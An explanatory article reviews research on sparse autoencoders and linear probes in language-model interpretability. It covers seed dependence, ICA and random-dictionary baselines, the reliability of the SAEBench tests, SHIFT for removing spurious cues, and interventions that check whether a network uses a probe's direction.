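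Cancelling pairs affect which latents look important. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. Removing only one latent of a cancelling pair worsens the predictions a lot, so these latents ranked high. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents.

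Delisle and Tan addressed this by removing the first principal component before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents that reappeared across seeds from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 had a similar effect. But the share across the whole dictionary remained between 44 and 68%, so very large activations explain only part of seed dependence.

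The change barely affected sparse probing. Delisle and Tan selected 20 latents for each of four text-classification tasks, on sentiment, news topics, product reviews and emotions, and averaged each latent over the tokens of a text. These are the average accuracies for four of the eight models:

| Model | Standard SAE | SAE without the first component | Raw activations | Raw activations without the first component |
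|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 75.1% | 74.8% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 78.8% | 79.7% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78.9% | 79.3% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5% | 80.8% | 86.0% | 86.0% |

Removing the first component from the raw activations made almost no difference (two right-hand columns), so that component contained little information about these labels that wasn't available elsewhere. This may explain the result, since latents that differ only in how they represent the component are unlikely to help or hurt the probe.

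In one clear exception, removing the component raised accuracy on Pythia-160M from 55.9% to 61.8% when the probe used only the last token. Delisle and Tan also selected latents by how informative it was to know whether they fired, ignoring how strongly. Ranking latents by class means gives more weight to those with large values, so very large activations might affect that ranking more.

### SAEs designed to be identifiable

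Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if separate training runs give nearly the same directions and the same codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. They prove that this holds approximately when the reconstruction is accurate, the latents that occur in the data point in sufficiently different directions, and the data contain enough different combinations of those latents.

Three variants of the TopK SAE each build on the one before. AbsTopK keeps the largest absolute values, so one latent can represent a direction and its opposite. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds a penalty that pushes the directions of latents likely to be active together towards right angles. iSAE-ME replaces the single encoder pass with five steps that correct one another, similar to the search in per-sample sparse coding.

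On artificial data with independent random directions, the improvement was dramatic. Nelson and colleagues matched the latents of two runs and divided the number active in both by the number active in at least one. This overlap rose from 0.11 for TopK to 0.997 for iSAE-ME. On Pythia-160M, where 40 latents are active at a time, the results were different:

| SAE | Overlap of active latents between runs | Approximate number shared, out of 40 | Sparse-probing accuracy |
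|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.398 | 23 | 90.9% |
| AbsTopK | 0.631 | 31 | 90.6% |
| iSAE | 0.526 | 28 | 90.7% |
| iSAE-ME | 0.375 | 22 | 90.8% |

The simplest change, allowing negative values, gave the largest gain. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but slightly less overlap than ordinary TopK. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower overlap to the difficulty of training this encoder. The iSAE penalty did make the codes easier to determine from the dictionary. When a classical search algorithm replaced the encoder, the overlap was 0.472 for iSAE, 0.398 for AbsTopK and 0.350 for TopK.

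Gerasimov and colleagues tried a more direct approach. They pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and was competitive on SAEBench. The drawback is that this requires training several SAEs first.

### Stable accuracy and stable latents

Nelson and colleagues found that the overlap between runs varied widely while probe accuracy barely changed. Changing the amount of training data and removing the first principal component also altered the latents far more than they altered average accuracy. Accuracy on individual settings was less stable when probes used a single latent, so the evidence for stable accuracy is strongest for probes that can combine several latents.

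These experiments measured probe accuracy and the overlap of latents separately. A more direct test would be to train the same probe on SAEs from several seeds and match the latents each probe selects. If the probes were equally accurate but selected unrelated latents, any of them could serve as a monitor, but a claim that the model represents the property through a particular latent would depend on the seed.

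## Comparison with neurons, principal components, independent components and random dictionaries

If very different SAEs give probes of similar accuracy, training an SAE may contribute less than it seems to. We can check this by running the same probing tasks on bases that take less compute to find, such as principal components, and on SAEs whose directions are partly random.

### The sparse-probing test in SAEBench

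Most of these comparisons use the sparse-probing test from *SAEBench* (2025). Its labels include a person's profession, the category and sentiment of product reviews, the language of a text, the programming language of code, and the topic of a news article. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs for the benchmark and scored them on eight measures, including this one.

For a task such as recognising articles about world news, the test averages each latent over all the tokens of an article, then selects k latents by the difference in class means and fits a linear probe to them, as Kantamneni and colleagues do. The score is the probe's accuracy on new articles, where guessing gives 50%. Karvonen and colleagues use k = 1, 2 and 5 but focus on k = 1, because a concept is easiest to interpret when it has a single latent.

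A high score at k = 1 means that the dictionary contains a latent whose average value separates the classes in these texts. The latent may still represent something other than the class. For instance, a latent that fires on the names of foreign ministers could separate world news from sport. The network may also not use the latent. Because the test picks the best of many thousands of latents, a wide dictionary is more likely to get a good score by chance.

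Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods outperform SAEs on several SAEBench tasks. They describe sparse probing as a diagnostic test of how well an SAE isolates concepts without being trained on labels for them.

### Neurons

Neurons are the easiest basis to obtain because they need no training. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024), an early comparison that used interventions instead of probes, found that neurons separated geographic facts about cities better than SAE latents did.

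SAEBench includes a test of this kind, RAVEL. It copies the values of selected latents from one city to another, for example from Tokyo to Paris. The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others.

Arora and colleagues later found that, on verb forms, neurons inside the MLPs matched SAE features, which also favours neurons. But a basis that is good for editing or tracing a computation isn't necessarily good for sparse probing, which depends on how well a few coordinates predict a label.

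### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the principal components one at a time:

1. Subtract the average activation from every activation.
2. Find the direction along which the results have the greatest variance.
3. Find the direction with the greatest variance among those at right angles to all the directions found so far, and repeat.

PCA is fast and has a unique solution if no two components have the same variance. But a direction can have high variance for reasons unrelated to any label. In the models that Delisle and Tan studied, one component contained most of the variance, yet removing it barely affected their probes.

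PCA also can't separate features of equal variance. Suppose two independent features have directions at right angles, and each has the value 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. The variance is then the same in every direction of the plane they span, so PCA can't pick out the feature directions.

### Independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) can separate these two features because it uses the shape of the distribution as well as its variance. Excess kurtosis, one measure of shape, is 0 for a Gaussian (bell curve) and high if most values are close to the average and a few are far from it. In the example, it is about 95 along either feature's direction and about 48 along the diagonal between them. It would be about 1 along a direction that mixed 100 such features equally. Mixtures of many features are almost Gaussian, so a very non-Gaussian direction is a good candidate for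 a single feature.

ICA has three steps:

1. Subtract the average activation.
2. Rewrite the activations in principal components and divide each one by its standard deviation, so that the variance is 1 in every direction.
3. Rotate the axes until the values along them are as non-Gaussian as possible.

ICA finds at most as many components as there are dimensions, so it can't give every feature its own component if the network uses superposition.

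Cunningham et al. (2023) used ICA as a baseline for their SAEs. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) argues that researchers underestimated ICA because standard software works badly on language model activations. A few very large activations distort the fit, and the software rejects a whole layer if one component fails to converge.

Liu and Han therefore scale every activation to length 1 before fitting. They also accept a layer once 95% of its components have converged, and if that fails, they try again with half as many components. With a million activations from GPT-2 Small, these changes raised the number of successful layers from 2 to 10 out of 12. By comparison, each SAE in Gemma Scope was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

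### ICA on the SAEBench tasks

A component's value can be positive or negative, whereas most SAE latents are never negative. Liu and Han split each component s into two coordinates, max(s, 0) and max(−s, 0), and the probe can select either one. The split preserves information that would otherwise be lost when the test averages over tokens. For example, a component with the value 3 on one token and −3 on another averages 0, as if it had been inactive on both, but its two coordinates each average 1.5. ICA's results therefore come partly from this nonlinear step. Liu and Han split principal components in the same way, so the comparison between PCA and ICA is fair.

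The experiments covered two layers in each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, with accuracy averaged over eight datasets. The paper plots accuracy against k without listing the values, but describes the pattern as the same in all three models. ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently beat both PCA and ITDA, a method that builds a dictionary with little training.

ICA has fewer coordinates to choose from, which makes a bad choice less likely, but this isn't enough to explain why it does well. Liu and Han tested this explanation by restricting Matryoshka SAEs for one layer of Gemma to their first, most general latents, and these smaller dictionaries did worse than ICA.

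Liu and Han also used an intervention test from SAEBench called targeted probe perturbation (TPP). It starts with a probe for each class, such as each news topic, then sets the N coordinates most associated with one class to zero and measures whether that class's probe gets worse while the others stay the same. ICA outperformed public SAEs when N was small or medium. With a larger N, the SAEs matched ICA and sometimes did better. Liu and Han point out that the same N is a much larger share of ICA's coordinates, so removing that many is more likely to damage the probes for other classes.

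ICA and SAEs find partly similar directions. Most ICA components had a moderate cosine similarity to the closest SAE direction, and some had no close match. SAE directions were more non-Gaussian than random directions, but less so than ICA directions. ICA can evidently use the shape of the activation distribution to recover some of what SAEs learn, with much less compute. Liu and Han recommend ICA as a first step and still see a use for SAEs when researchers need a large, detailed set of features.

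### SAEs with random parts

A more basic comparison is with directions that have no meaning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which some weights kept their random starting values:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the encoder.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that compute each latent's reading are random. Training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.
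- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above, which allows an angle of about 37°.

The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probe accuracy, k = 1 | Probe accuracy, k = 5 | RAVEL score |
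|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 72.1% | 84.9% | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 69.2% | 79.7% | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 65.9% | 72.3% | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 63.8% | 73.1% | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. These two scores come from different baselines, the first with a frozen decoder and the second with a soft-frozen one, and neither baseline was close to the trained SAE on both tests.

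Statistical tests in the paper's appendix also show that training helps. Across three model layers, two SAE designs and several versions of the baselines, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons at k = 1. If training made no difference, we would expect one or two such results by chance. With five latents, its lead over the best baseline was between 3 and 8%.

The frozen decoder baseline also doesn't give a probe fully random features, because a probe uses only the encoder, which is fully trained in this baseline. The random directions in the table's frozen decoder were also drawn to match the covariance of real activations, so they favour directions with high variance. The frozen encoder is a better test of random features, because its readings are random weighted sums and training changes only when they count as active. Its probes did worst at k = 1, but their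 score of 63.8% is still well above chance.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its many latents will match a concept by chance. We can estimate how accurate such a chance match would be. If activations varied equally in all 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream and the means of two classes were four standard deviations apart, the best linear probe would be about 98% accurate. The best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 to the ideal direction and would be about 57% accurate. If the activations and the difference between the classes were confined to 100 dimensions, the best random direction would be about 80% accurate. A wide random dictionary can therefore do well if activations mostly vary in a small number of dimensions.

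The soft-frozen decoder was inspired by the training of one SAE. After 5% of training, the SAE already explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. If this is typical, it may help explain why SAEs with different seeds end up with different latents. However, the directions could still have moved later in training with only a small effect on the reconstruction.

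The random baselines also produced latents that seemed interpretable. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and a second model used the description to predict which texts would activate the latent. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained BatchTopK SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. A latent can therefore have an accurate description even if its direction has hardly moved from a random starting point.

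### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained ordinary TopK SAEs on several versions of the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

- the normal trained model
- a model whose weights were all replaced by Gaussian noise, with the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix
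- the same, but with the original token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and output weights
- the model as it was before training
- a control, in which the trained model received new random noise in place of each token's embedding, even when a token appeared twice

A language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents per SAE. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent. The AUC for this task was similar for trained and randomised models in many settings, and close to chance for the control. The randomised models' reconstruction measures, such as variance explained, also tended to be closer to the trained model's than to the control's.

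A random network can produce interpretable latents because its input already has structure. The word "water" has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so even random layers pass on a signal that the word is present. An SAE can find that signal, and "fires on the word water" then correctly describes the latent. In the control, the word's embedding changes each time, so there is no such signal. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE might faithfully describe a random network in this way, but they object to using a high score as evidence that the SAE has found something the network learned.

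The trained and randomised models did differ in how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract properties. In the randomised models, latents mostly continued to respond to one or a few tokens.

Earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that similar scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models. In a 2024 study of chess-playing models, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is different because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, aren't necessarily rare in the way that most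 words are.

These scores measure descriptions and reconstructions, so the results apply to probing only indirectly. But some SAEBench labels, such as the language of a text, can be guessed from individual words, so a probe on latents from a random network could probably do well on those tasks too. A probing task is better evidence of learned features if the label can't be guessed from single words.

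### Can sparse-probing scores rank dictionaries?

Many of the differences above are only a few percentage points. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured how large a difference has to be to be meaningful. Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, ran its tests five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the test's random seed. The table also includes a newer version of sparse probing, which uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues and chooses the strength of the probe's L1 penalty by cross-validation. The last column is the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs that have each been tested once.

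| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, k = 1 | 72.2% | 0.9 points | 3.5 points |
| Original tasks, k = 5 | 85.2% | 0.3 points | 1.2 points |
| 113 tasks, k = 1 | 76.3% | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 113 tasks, k = 5 | 80.0% | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |

The 2.9-point gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder at k = 1 would be too small to trust from single runs. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, which reduces the noise, but the gap still wasn't statistically significant. At k = 5, the gap was 5.2 points and the test is less noisy, so the advantage of training is easier to see.

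To check whether sparse-probing scores are valid as well as repeatable, Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features. SAEs whose directions were closer to the true ones tended to score higher. For labels that matched a single feature, the rank correlation between closeness and score was 0.70 at k = 1 and 0.76 at k = 4. For features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn, it was close to zero at k = 1, as expected.

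At k = 16, almost every SAE scored above 99% on the single-feature tasks, although the average similarity of their directions to the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across SAEs. An easy probing task therefore can't distinguish a mediocre dictionary from a good one.

The scores are also unreliable for comparing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. On the original tasks at k = 1, a different variant scored highest with each seed. The version with 113 tasks detected a small real difference between the variants at k = 1 and k = 5, and Chanin considers it the most reliable of the tests.

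TPP did much worse. With N = 10, the standard setting, its scores did not correlate with how well an SAE recovered the true features. With N = 500, its scores fell as SAEs were trained longer, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin recommends against evaluating SAEs with TPP or a related test, spurious correlation removal (SCR). ICA's advantage on TPP is therefore weak evidence that its components are better than SAE latents. Liu and Han knew of Chanin's results and warn against relying on TPP alone.

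### Replies in defence of SAEs

Karvonen and colleagues argue that no single measure can capture the quality of an SAE, so a weak result on one test shouldn't be enough to judge it. They found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of their eight measures, despite having larger reconstruction error. Two of those five measures are TPP and SCR, which weakens the result as evidence that SAE research is making progress.

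Another defence is that a concept may correspond to a group of latents, in which case tests with a single latent underestimate what an SAE has learned. Korznikov and colleagues reply that their baselines remained competitive with five latents. They add that researchers usually label and edit latents one at a time, so an SAE whose latents were meaningful only in groups would be much less useful. However, in their layer 12 results, the trained BatchTopK SAE's lead over its best random baseline was larger with five latents than with one, which gives this defence some support.

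Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs themselves. They propose that researchers who introduce a new SAE design train the three random baselines on the same data and report the gap between the SAE and each baseline on every measure. ICA would be a useful additional baseline for sparse probing, because an SAE can beat random directions and still be no better than ICA, which takes far less compute.

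## What a basis adds to the explanation of a probe

A basis can make a probe easier to explain even if it doesn't make the probe more accurate. A raw-activation probe is a single direction with thousands of weights, and reading them one by one reveals little. An SAE probe with 16 latents has 16 weights, and we can name each latent by looking at the texts that activate it.

### Naming the latents in a probe

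To name a latent, researchers usually run the language model on a large collection of text, gather the passages where the latent has its highest values, and ask another language model what they have in common. Kantamneni and colleagues did this for the single most predictive latent in each of their tasks. These are some of the results:

| Task | Automatic description of the best latent | AUC of that latent alone |
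|---|---|---|
| Athlete plays basketball | basketball teams, players and terms | 0.943 |
| News story is fake | conspiracy theories and secretive organisations | 0.968 |
| Place is in Italy | names of researchers and scientific authors | 0.989 |
| Headline is from the Obama years | strings of numbers | 0.782 |
| News article is on a given topic (three tasks) | mathematical or programming notation | 0.988 to 0.991 |

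The first two descriptions fit their tasks. The third is probably wrong, because a latent that separates Italian places from others almost perfectly must respond to something Italian. The latent in the fourth row may respond to a quirk of the dataset.

In the last row, the same latent was the best one for three different news topics and also had an AUC of 1.0 on a task about whether a text is short. It can't represent three topics at once, so the researchers concluded that it tracks the length of the text. Finding the same latent in all of these tasks exposed the problem, which a high AUC on any one of them would not have done.

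### Two flawed datasets

In two cases, a latent led Kantamneni and colleagues to an error in the data. The first error was in CoLA, an established dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent from their widest SAE had an AUC of 0.76 and seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. It also fired on some sentences labelled "grammatical", such as "He will can go" and "An example of these substances be tobacco". They then asked three language models to judge 1,000 CoLA sentences. The majority vote differed from the label in 25% of cases, compared with 13% in an earlier check by native speakers.

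The true error rate is probably below 25%. The latent also fired strongly on "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which the three models' vote labelled ungrammatical. The word order is unusual, but the sentence is correct English. The latent and the models may both fail to separate unusual sentences from ungrammatical ones.

When Kantamneni and colleagues used the majority vote as the correct answer, the latent was about as accurate as an SAE probe with 128 latents and a raw-activation probe. On the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the latent did best and the raw-activation probe worst. This is weaker evidence for the latent than it seems, because with only two possible answers, a classifier is right on these sentences whenever it disagrees with the label. Random guessing would do that half the time, and a classifier that fits the labels less closely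 has an automatic advantage. Since overall accuracy was about the same, the latent must have done worse on the other sentences.

The second dataset contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. A latent with an AUC of 0.82 fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, although its automatic description mentioned statistical data. The researchers found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space. Since their probes use the activation at the last token, a probe could do well on this task without detecting anything else about how the text was written.

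### Finding the same flaws without an SAE

Kantamneni and colleagues later used raw-activation probes to find both flaws. They listed the CoLA sentences labeled grammatical that logistic regression most confidently rated as ungrammatical. Most were clearly ungrammatical, such as "Susan hopes herself to sleep", and the sentence about tobacco appeared again. For the AI texts, they ran the trained probe on more than 2.5 million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, and averaged its score for each distinct token. The tokens with the highest averages were mostly punctuation.

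Researchers can name a raw-activation probe the way they name a latent, by looking at the texts that score high on it. This is a stronger baseline than reading the probe's largest weights, the method Anthropic's team used to look for shortcuts in its raw-activation probe for harmful requests.

Kantamneni and Engels (2025) still see two advantages for latents. Latents are convenient because sites such as Neuronpedia already provide descriptions and examples. An SAE probe can also separate several cues. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that their corpus method might miss a misleading cue that is only the second or third most important.

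For example, suppose a probe adds 5 to the score if a text ends in a full stop and 2 if its vocabulary is formal. Texts with both cues score 7, texts with only the full stop score 5, and texts with only formal vocabulary score 2. Every high-scoring text ends in a full stop, so a reader could easily overlook the vocabulary. An SAE probe might have a separate latent for each cue.

Kantamneni and Engels suggest that SAEs might outperform other methods on a benchmark in which researchers have to do many such investigations in a short time. Smith and colleagues also found SAEs quick when they used latents to clean their data on harmful intent, but they think they could plausibly have found the misleading cues without SAEs, given more time. Both teams are describing their own experience, so a timed comparison would be useful.

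### Removing latents that seem irrelevant

Once the latents have names, a person or a language model can remove the ones that seem irrelevant. When Kantamneni and colleagues had o1 judge relevance, pruning raised AUC by no more than 0.052 on two of three tasks.

The "living room" task shows how descriptions can both help and mislead. A latent for technical terms from computing and engineering had the second-highest AUC on English text, 0.92, but only 0.45 on the French translations. o1 ranked it seventh of eight, so pruning removed it. But o1 ranked the laboratory-equipment latent last, even though it was the best one on the French text.

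The third task was to identify politicians. The paper's main text says that pruning increased the AUC by 0.077, but it then concludes that the task needs all eight latents, and the appendix lists the task as a failure. The change was therefore almost certainly a decrease. If so, pruning lowered the AUC on this task by more than it raised it on either of the others, and a researcher without labelled examples from the shifted data couldn't have known when to prune.

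### SHIFT

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger gain from removing latents. Its method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), is for cases where a misleading cue predicts the training labels perfectly, so no one can tell from the labels which cue the classifier should use.

In one experiment, a linear classifier was trained on activations from Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could learn gender instead of profession. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

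SHIFT has four steps:

1. Find the latents that most affect the classifier's output. Marks and colleagues used SAEs for several parts of every layer, not just the layer that the classifier reads.
2. Read the texts that activate each latent, and the words it makes more likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero inside the model.
4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the original data.

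Testing thousands of latents one at a time would be slow, so the first step uses an approximation. If m is the classifier's loss and zᵢ is the value of latent i, setting the latent to zero changes the loss by about −zᵢ·∂m/∂zᵢ. Marks and colleagues make this more accurate by averaging the gradient over ten points between zero and the latent's actual value. In the third step, they subtract only zᵢdᵢ from the activation, so the SAE's reconstruction error stays in the model.

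The first step produced 67 latents, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. The table shows accuracy on the balanced test data. The gender column gives the share of answers that match the person's gender, so 50% would mean the classifier ignores gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
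| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents removed, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT almost matched a classifier trained on balanced labels, although it used no such labels. Its success depended heavily on the basis. Marks and colleagues had planned to judge neurons in the same way, but could interpret essentially none of them. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose which neurons to remove, the result was much worse.

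SHIFT also did better than concept bottleneck probing, which lets the classifier use only an activation's similarity to a set of chosen concepts. That method reached 83.3% on profession and 67.7% on the worst group. But once a person has read the latents and knows that the problem is gender, they could use other remedies, such as training a gender probe on unrelated text and removing its direction from the activations. The study shows that people can use latents to identify and remove an unknown cue. It doesn't compare latents with this kind of probe, so it doesn't show that they are the best way to remove a cue that has already been identified.

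The evidence also comes from one task and one very small model. Kantamneni and colleagues call the result promising but note that it is a single example. SAEBench adapts SHIFT into an automated test of spurious correlation removal. Chanin criticizes the use of that test to rank SAEs, not the use of SHIFT by a person to repair a classifier.

### Why a direction can't go through the encoder

In SHIFT, the latents come from activations. A researcher might instead have a finished probe and want to know which latents make up its direction. The same question arises for a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, explain why putting either through the SAE's encoder gives misleading results, even though both have as many entries as an activation.

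Their main example is a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They took multiple-choice questions, paired an answer that shows the behaviour with one that doesn't, and averaged the difference between the two activations:

v = average of (x₊ − x₋).

In an SAE from Gemma Scope, the strongest latent for v had a value of 95.0. The same latent had a value of 89.1 for a vector of zeros, and the two inputs shared four of their top five latents. The code for v therefore mostly reflected the constants in the encoder.

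These constants are large because ordinary activations have components that don't depend on the text. Along the strongest latent's direction, this shared component is very negative, so the SAE has learned a constant of about +86 that brings the latent's typical reading close to zero. Subtracting x₋ from x₊ removes the shared component, but the encoder still adds the constant. Making v longer doesn't help, because v contributes only about 6 of the 95.0. Multiplying it by ten would raise the reading to about 149, even further from its usual value.

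Removing the constants would leave a second problem, because v has meaningful negative components and an SAE's code can't contain negative values. Of the latents active on either kind of answer, 51.2% were more active on the answers without the behaviour, and part of v's effect is to reduce these latents.

A negative component can also appear as a positive value of an unrelated latent. Mayne and colleagues found a latent, A, that fired strongly on the answers without the behaviour, and another, B, that rarely fired on answers with or without it. The directions of A and B have a cosine similarity of −0.82, so a vector whose only component is −1 along A has a component of +0.82 along B. The code for the steering vector v contained B but not A, so a reader would think that v adds B when it mainly reduces A.

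The same problems apply to a probe's weights. The length of the weight vector is also arbitrary, since doubling w and b leaves every yes-or-no decision unchanged. But an encoder with constants can give the longer vector a different code.

Searching for a sparse code with the SAE's dictionary avoids the encoder's constants, but the search has to allow negative weights. Reducing A and adding B may then explain v almost equally well. Both explanations may be correct in different contexts, since adding v to an activation could reduce A if A is present and activate B if it isn't.

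Mayne and colleagues propose encoding x₊ and x₋ separately and subtracting the codes. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the difference can have negative entries, though each pair now includes two reconstruction errors. They left testing this to future work. For a raw-activation probe, we can similarly explain the scores instead of the weights. As shown earlier, each score is the sum of a contribution zᵢ(w·dᵢ) from each latent i, a constant, and a contribution from the reconstruction error. This last term can be large, as it was for the deception probe.

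### Directions that are decodable but not used

Even a complete list of latents explains only how the probe works. The network itself may not use the direction that the probe reads. Emneby and colleagues tested this by comparing three ways of finding a direction for the same property:

- ordinary least squares, with no penalty
- ridge regression
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which ignores prediction error and trains the direction so that changing the activation along it has the right effect on the network's output

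One of their tests used Llama-2-7B and the birth years of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. Each prompt ended with "was born in 19", so the model's next digit gave the decade. To test a direction v of length 1, they took two people, such as one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s, and gave the first person's activation the second person's value along v:

x₁ + (v·x₂ − v·x₁)v.

If the model uses v to represent birth years, its prediction should move from 2 towards 8. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the new prediction and the second person's decade, so a lower loss means the direction is more faithful to what the model uses. Copying a real person's value reduces the risk of pushing the model into a state it never reaches naturally.

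| Direction | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The least-squares direction predicted birth years best on the data used to fit it, but changing the activation along it had almost no effect. The intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. This happens because the formula for a probe's weights divides by variance. Without a penalty, a direction that hardly varies can get a very large weight from a tiny covariance with the label. To check whether a combination of these directions might matter even if none did alone, Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search among the 100 principal components with the largest least-squares weights. They found no direction that affected the output.

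Testing on new examples would have revealed the problem with this probe, since its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on people it wasn't fitted to, while the ridge probe's error barely changed. But a probe can predict well on new data even if the network doesn't use the directions it finds. Emneby and colleagues also studied a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, where they could calculate the correct output after every intervention. On new sequences, the least-squares probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's error, yet intervening along the least-squares probe's directions still had almost no effect.

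They advise training ridge probes with a range of penalties, testing each by intervention, and choosing the one with the lowest intervention loss. Choosing the penalty by prediction error can favour a direction the network doesn't use. Choosing it by variance doesn't work either, because the variance along the probe's direction keeps rising with the penalty. In Llama, the intervention loss fell as the penalty grew but rose again when the penalty became too large. The best ridge direction put little weight on the first principal component, whose variance was about 6,700 times higher than the variance along the ridge direction.

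The ridge direction gave only partial control over the model. The typical error, measured as the square root of the intervention loss, fell from 3.7 decades to 2.7, and even DAS reached only 2.5. The researchers chose the penalty and measured the loss on the same data, which may slightly overstate the ridge result. They also tested only one large model and only probes that predict a number, whereas most probes are classifiers.

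SAE probes, which Emneby and colleagues didn't test, might avoid the least-squares probe's failure, because an SAE gains little from representing directions with very low variance. But Kantamneni and colleagues chose latents by how well they separate the classes, which doesn't show that the model uses them. Marks and colleagues chose latents by their effect on the classifier's output and then confirmed that effect by removing them, which is much better evidence that the classifier depended on them.

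## The local interaction basis and other bases built from the network's computation

Emneby and colleagues first found a direction and then intervened to check whether the network used it. Another approach is to build the whole basis from what the network uses. PCA, ICA and ordinary SAEs can't do this because they take only activations as input, and a direction that affects the network's output can look the same in the activations as one that doesn't.

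In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) therefore also used the network's gradients, which measure how much each direction affects the next layer. They assumed that a network has no more features than dimensions, so the local interaction basis (LIB) is a basis in the strict sense. They knew of the evidence for superposition but wanted to test this simpler assumption.

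### Parts of a network that have no effect

The theory comes from a companion paper, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024). It starts from degeneracy, the fact that many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour.

Suppose two neurons have the same value on every input. A neuron in the next layer with weights 3 and 1 on them behaves the same as one with weights 2 and 2, or 4 and 0. Someone reading the weights could conclude that the second neuron matters a little, as much as the first, or not at all. If the next layer has 60 neurons, its weights can change in 60 independent ways without affecting its output. This ambiguity arises because the difference between the two neurons never varies, and it disappears when that direction is removed.

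Activations can also vary a lot along a direction that has no effect on the output. If the next layer depends on two neurons only through their sum, their difference can take any value without changing the output. The activations alone don't show this, but the gradients do, because the gradient along the difference is zero on every input.

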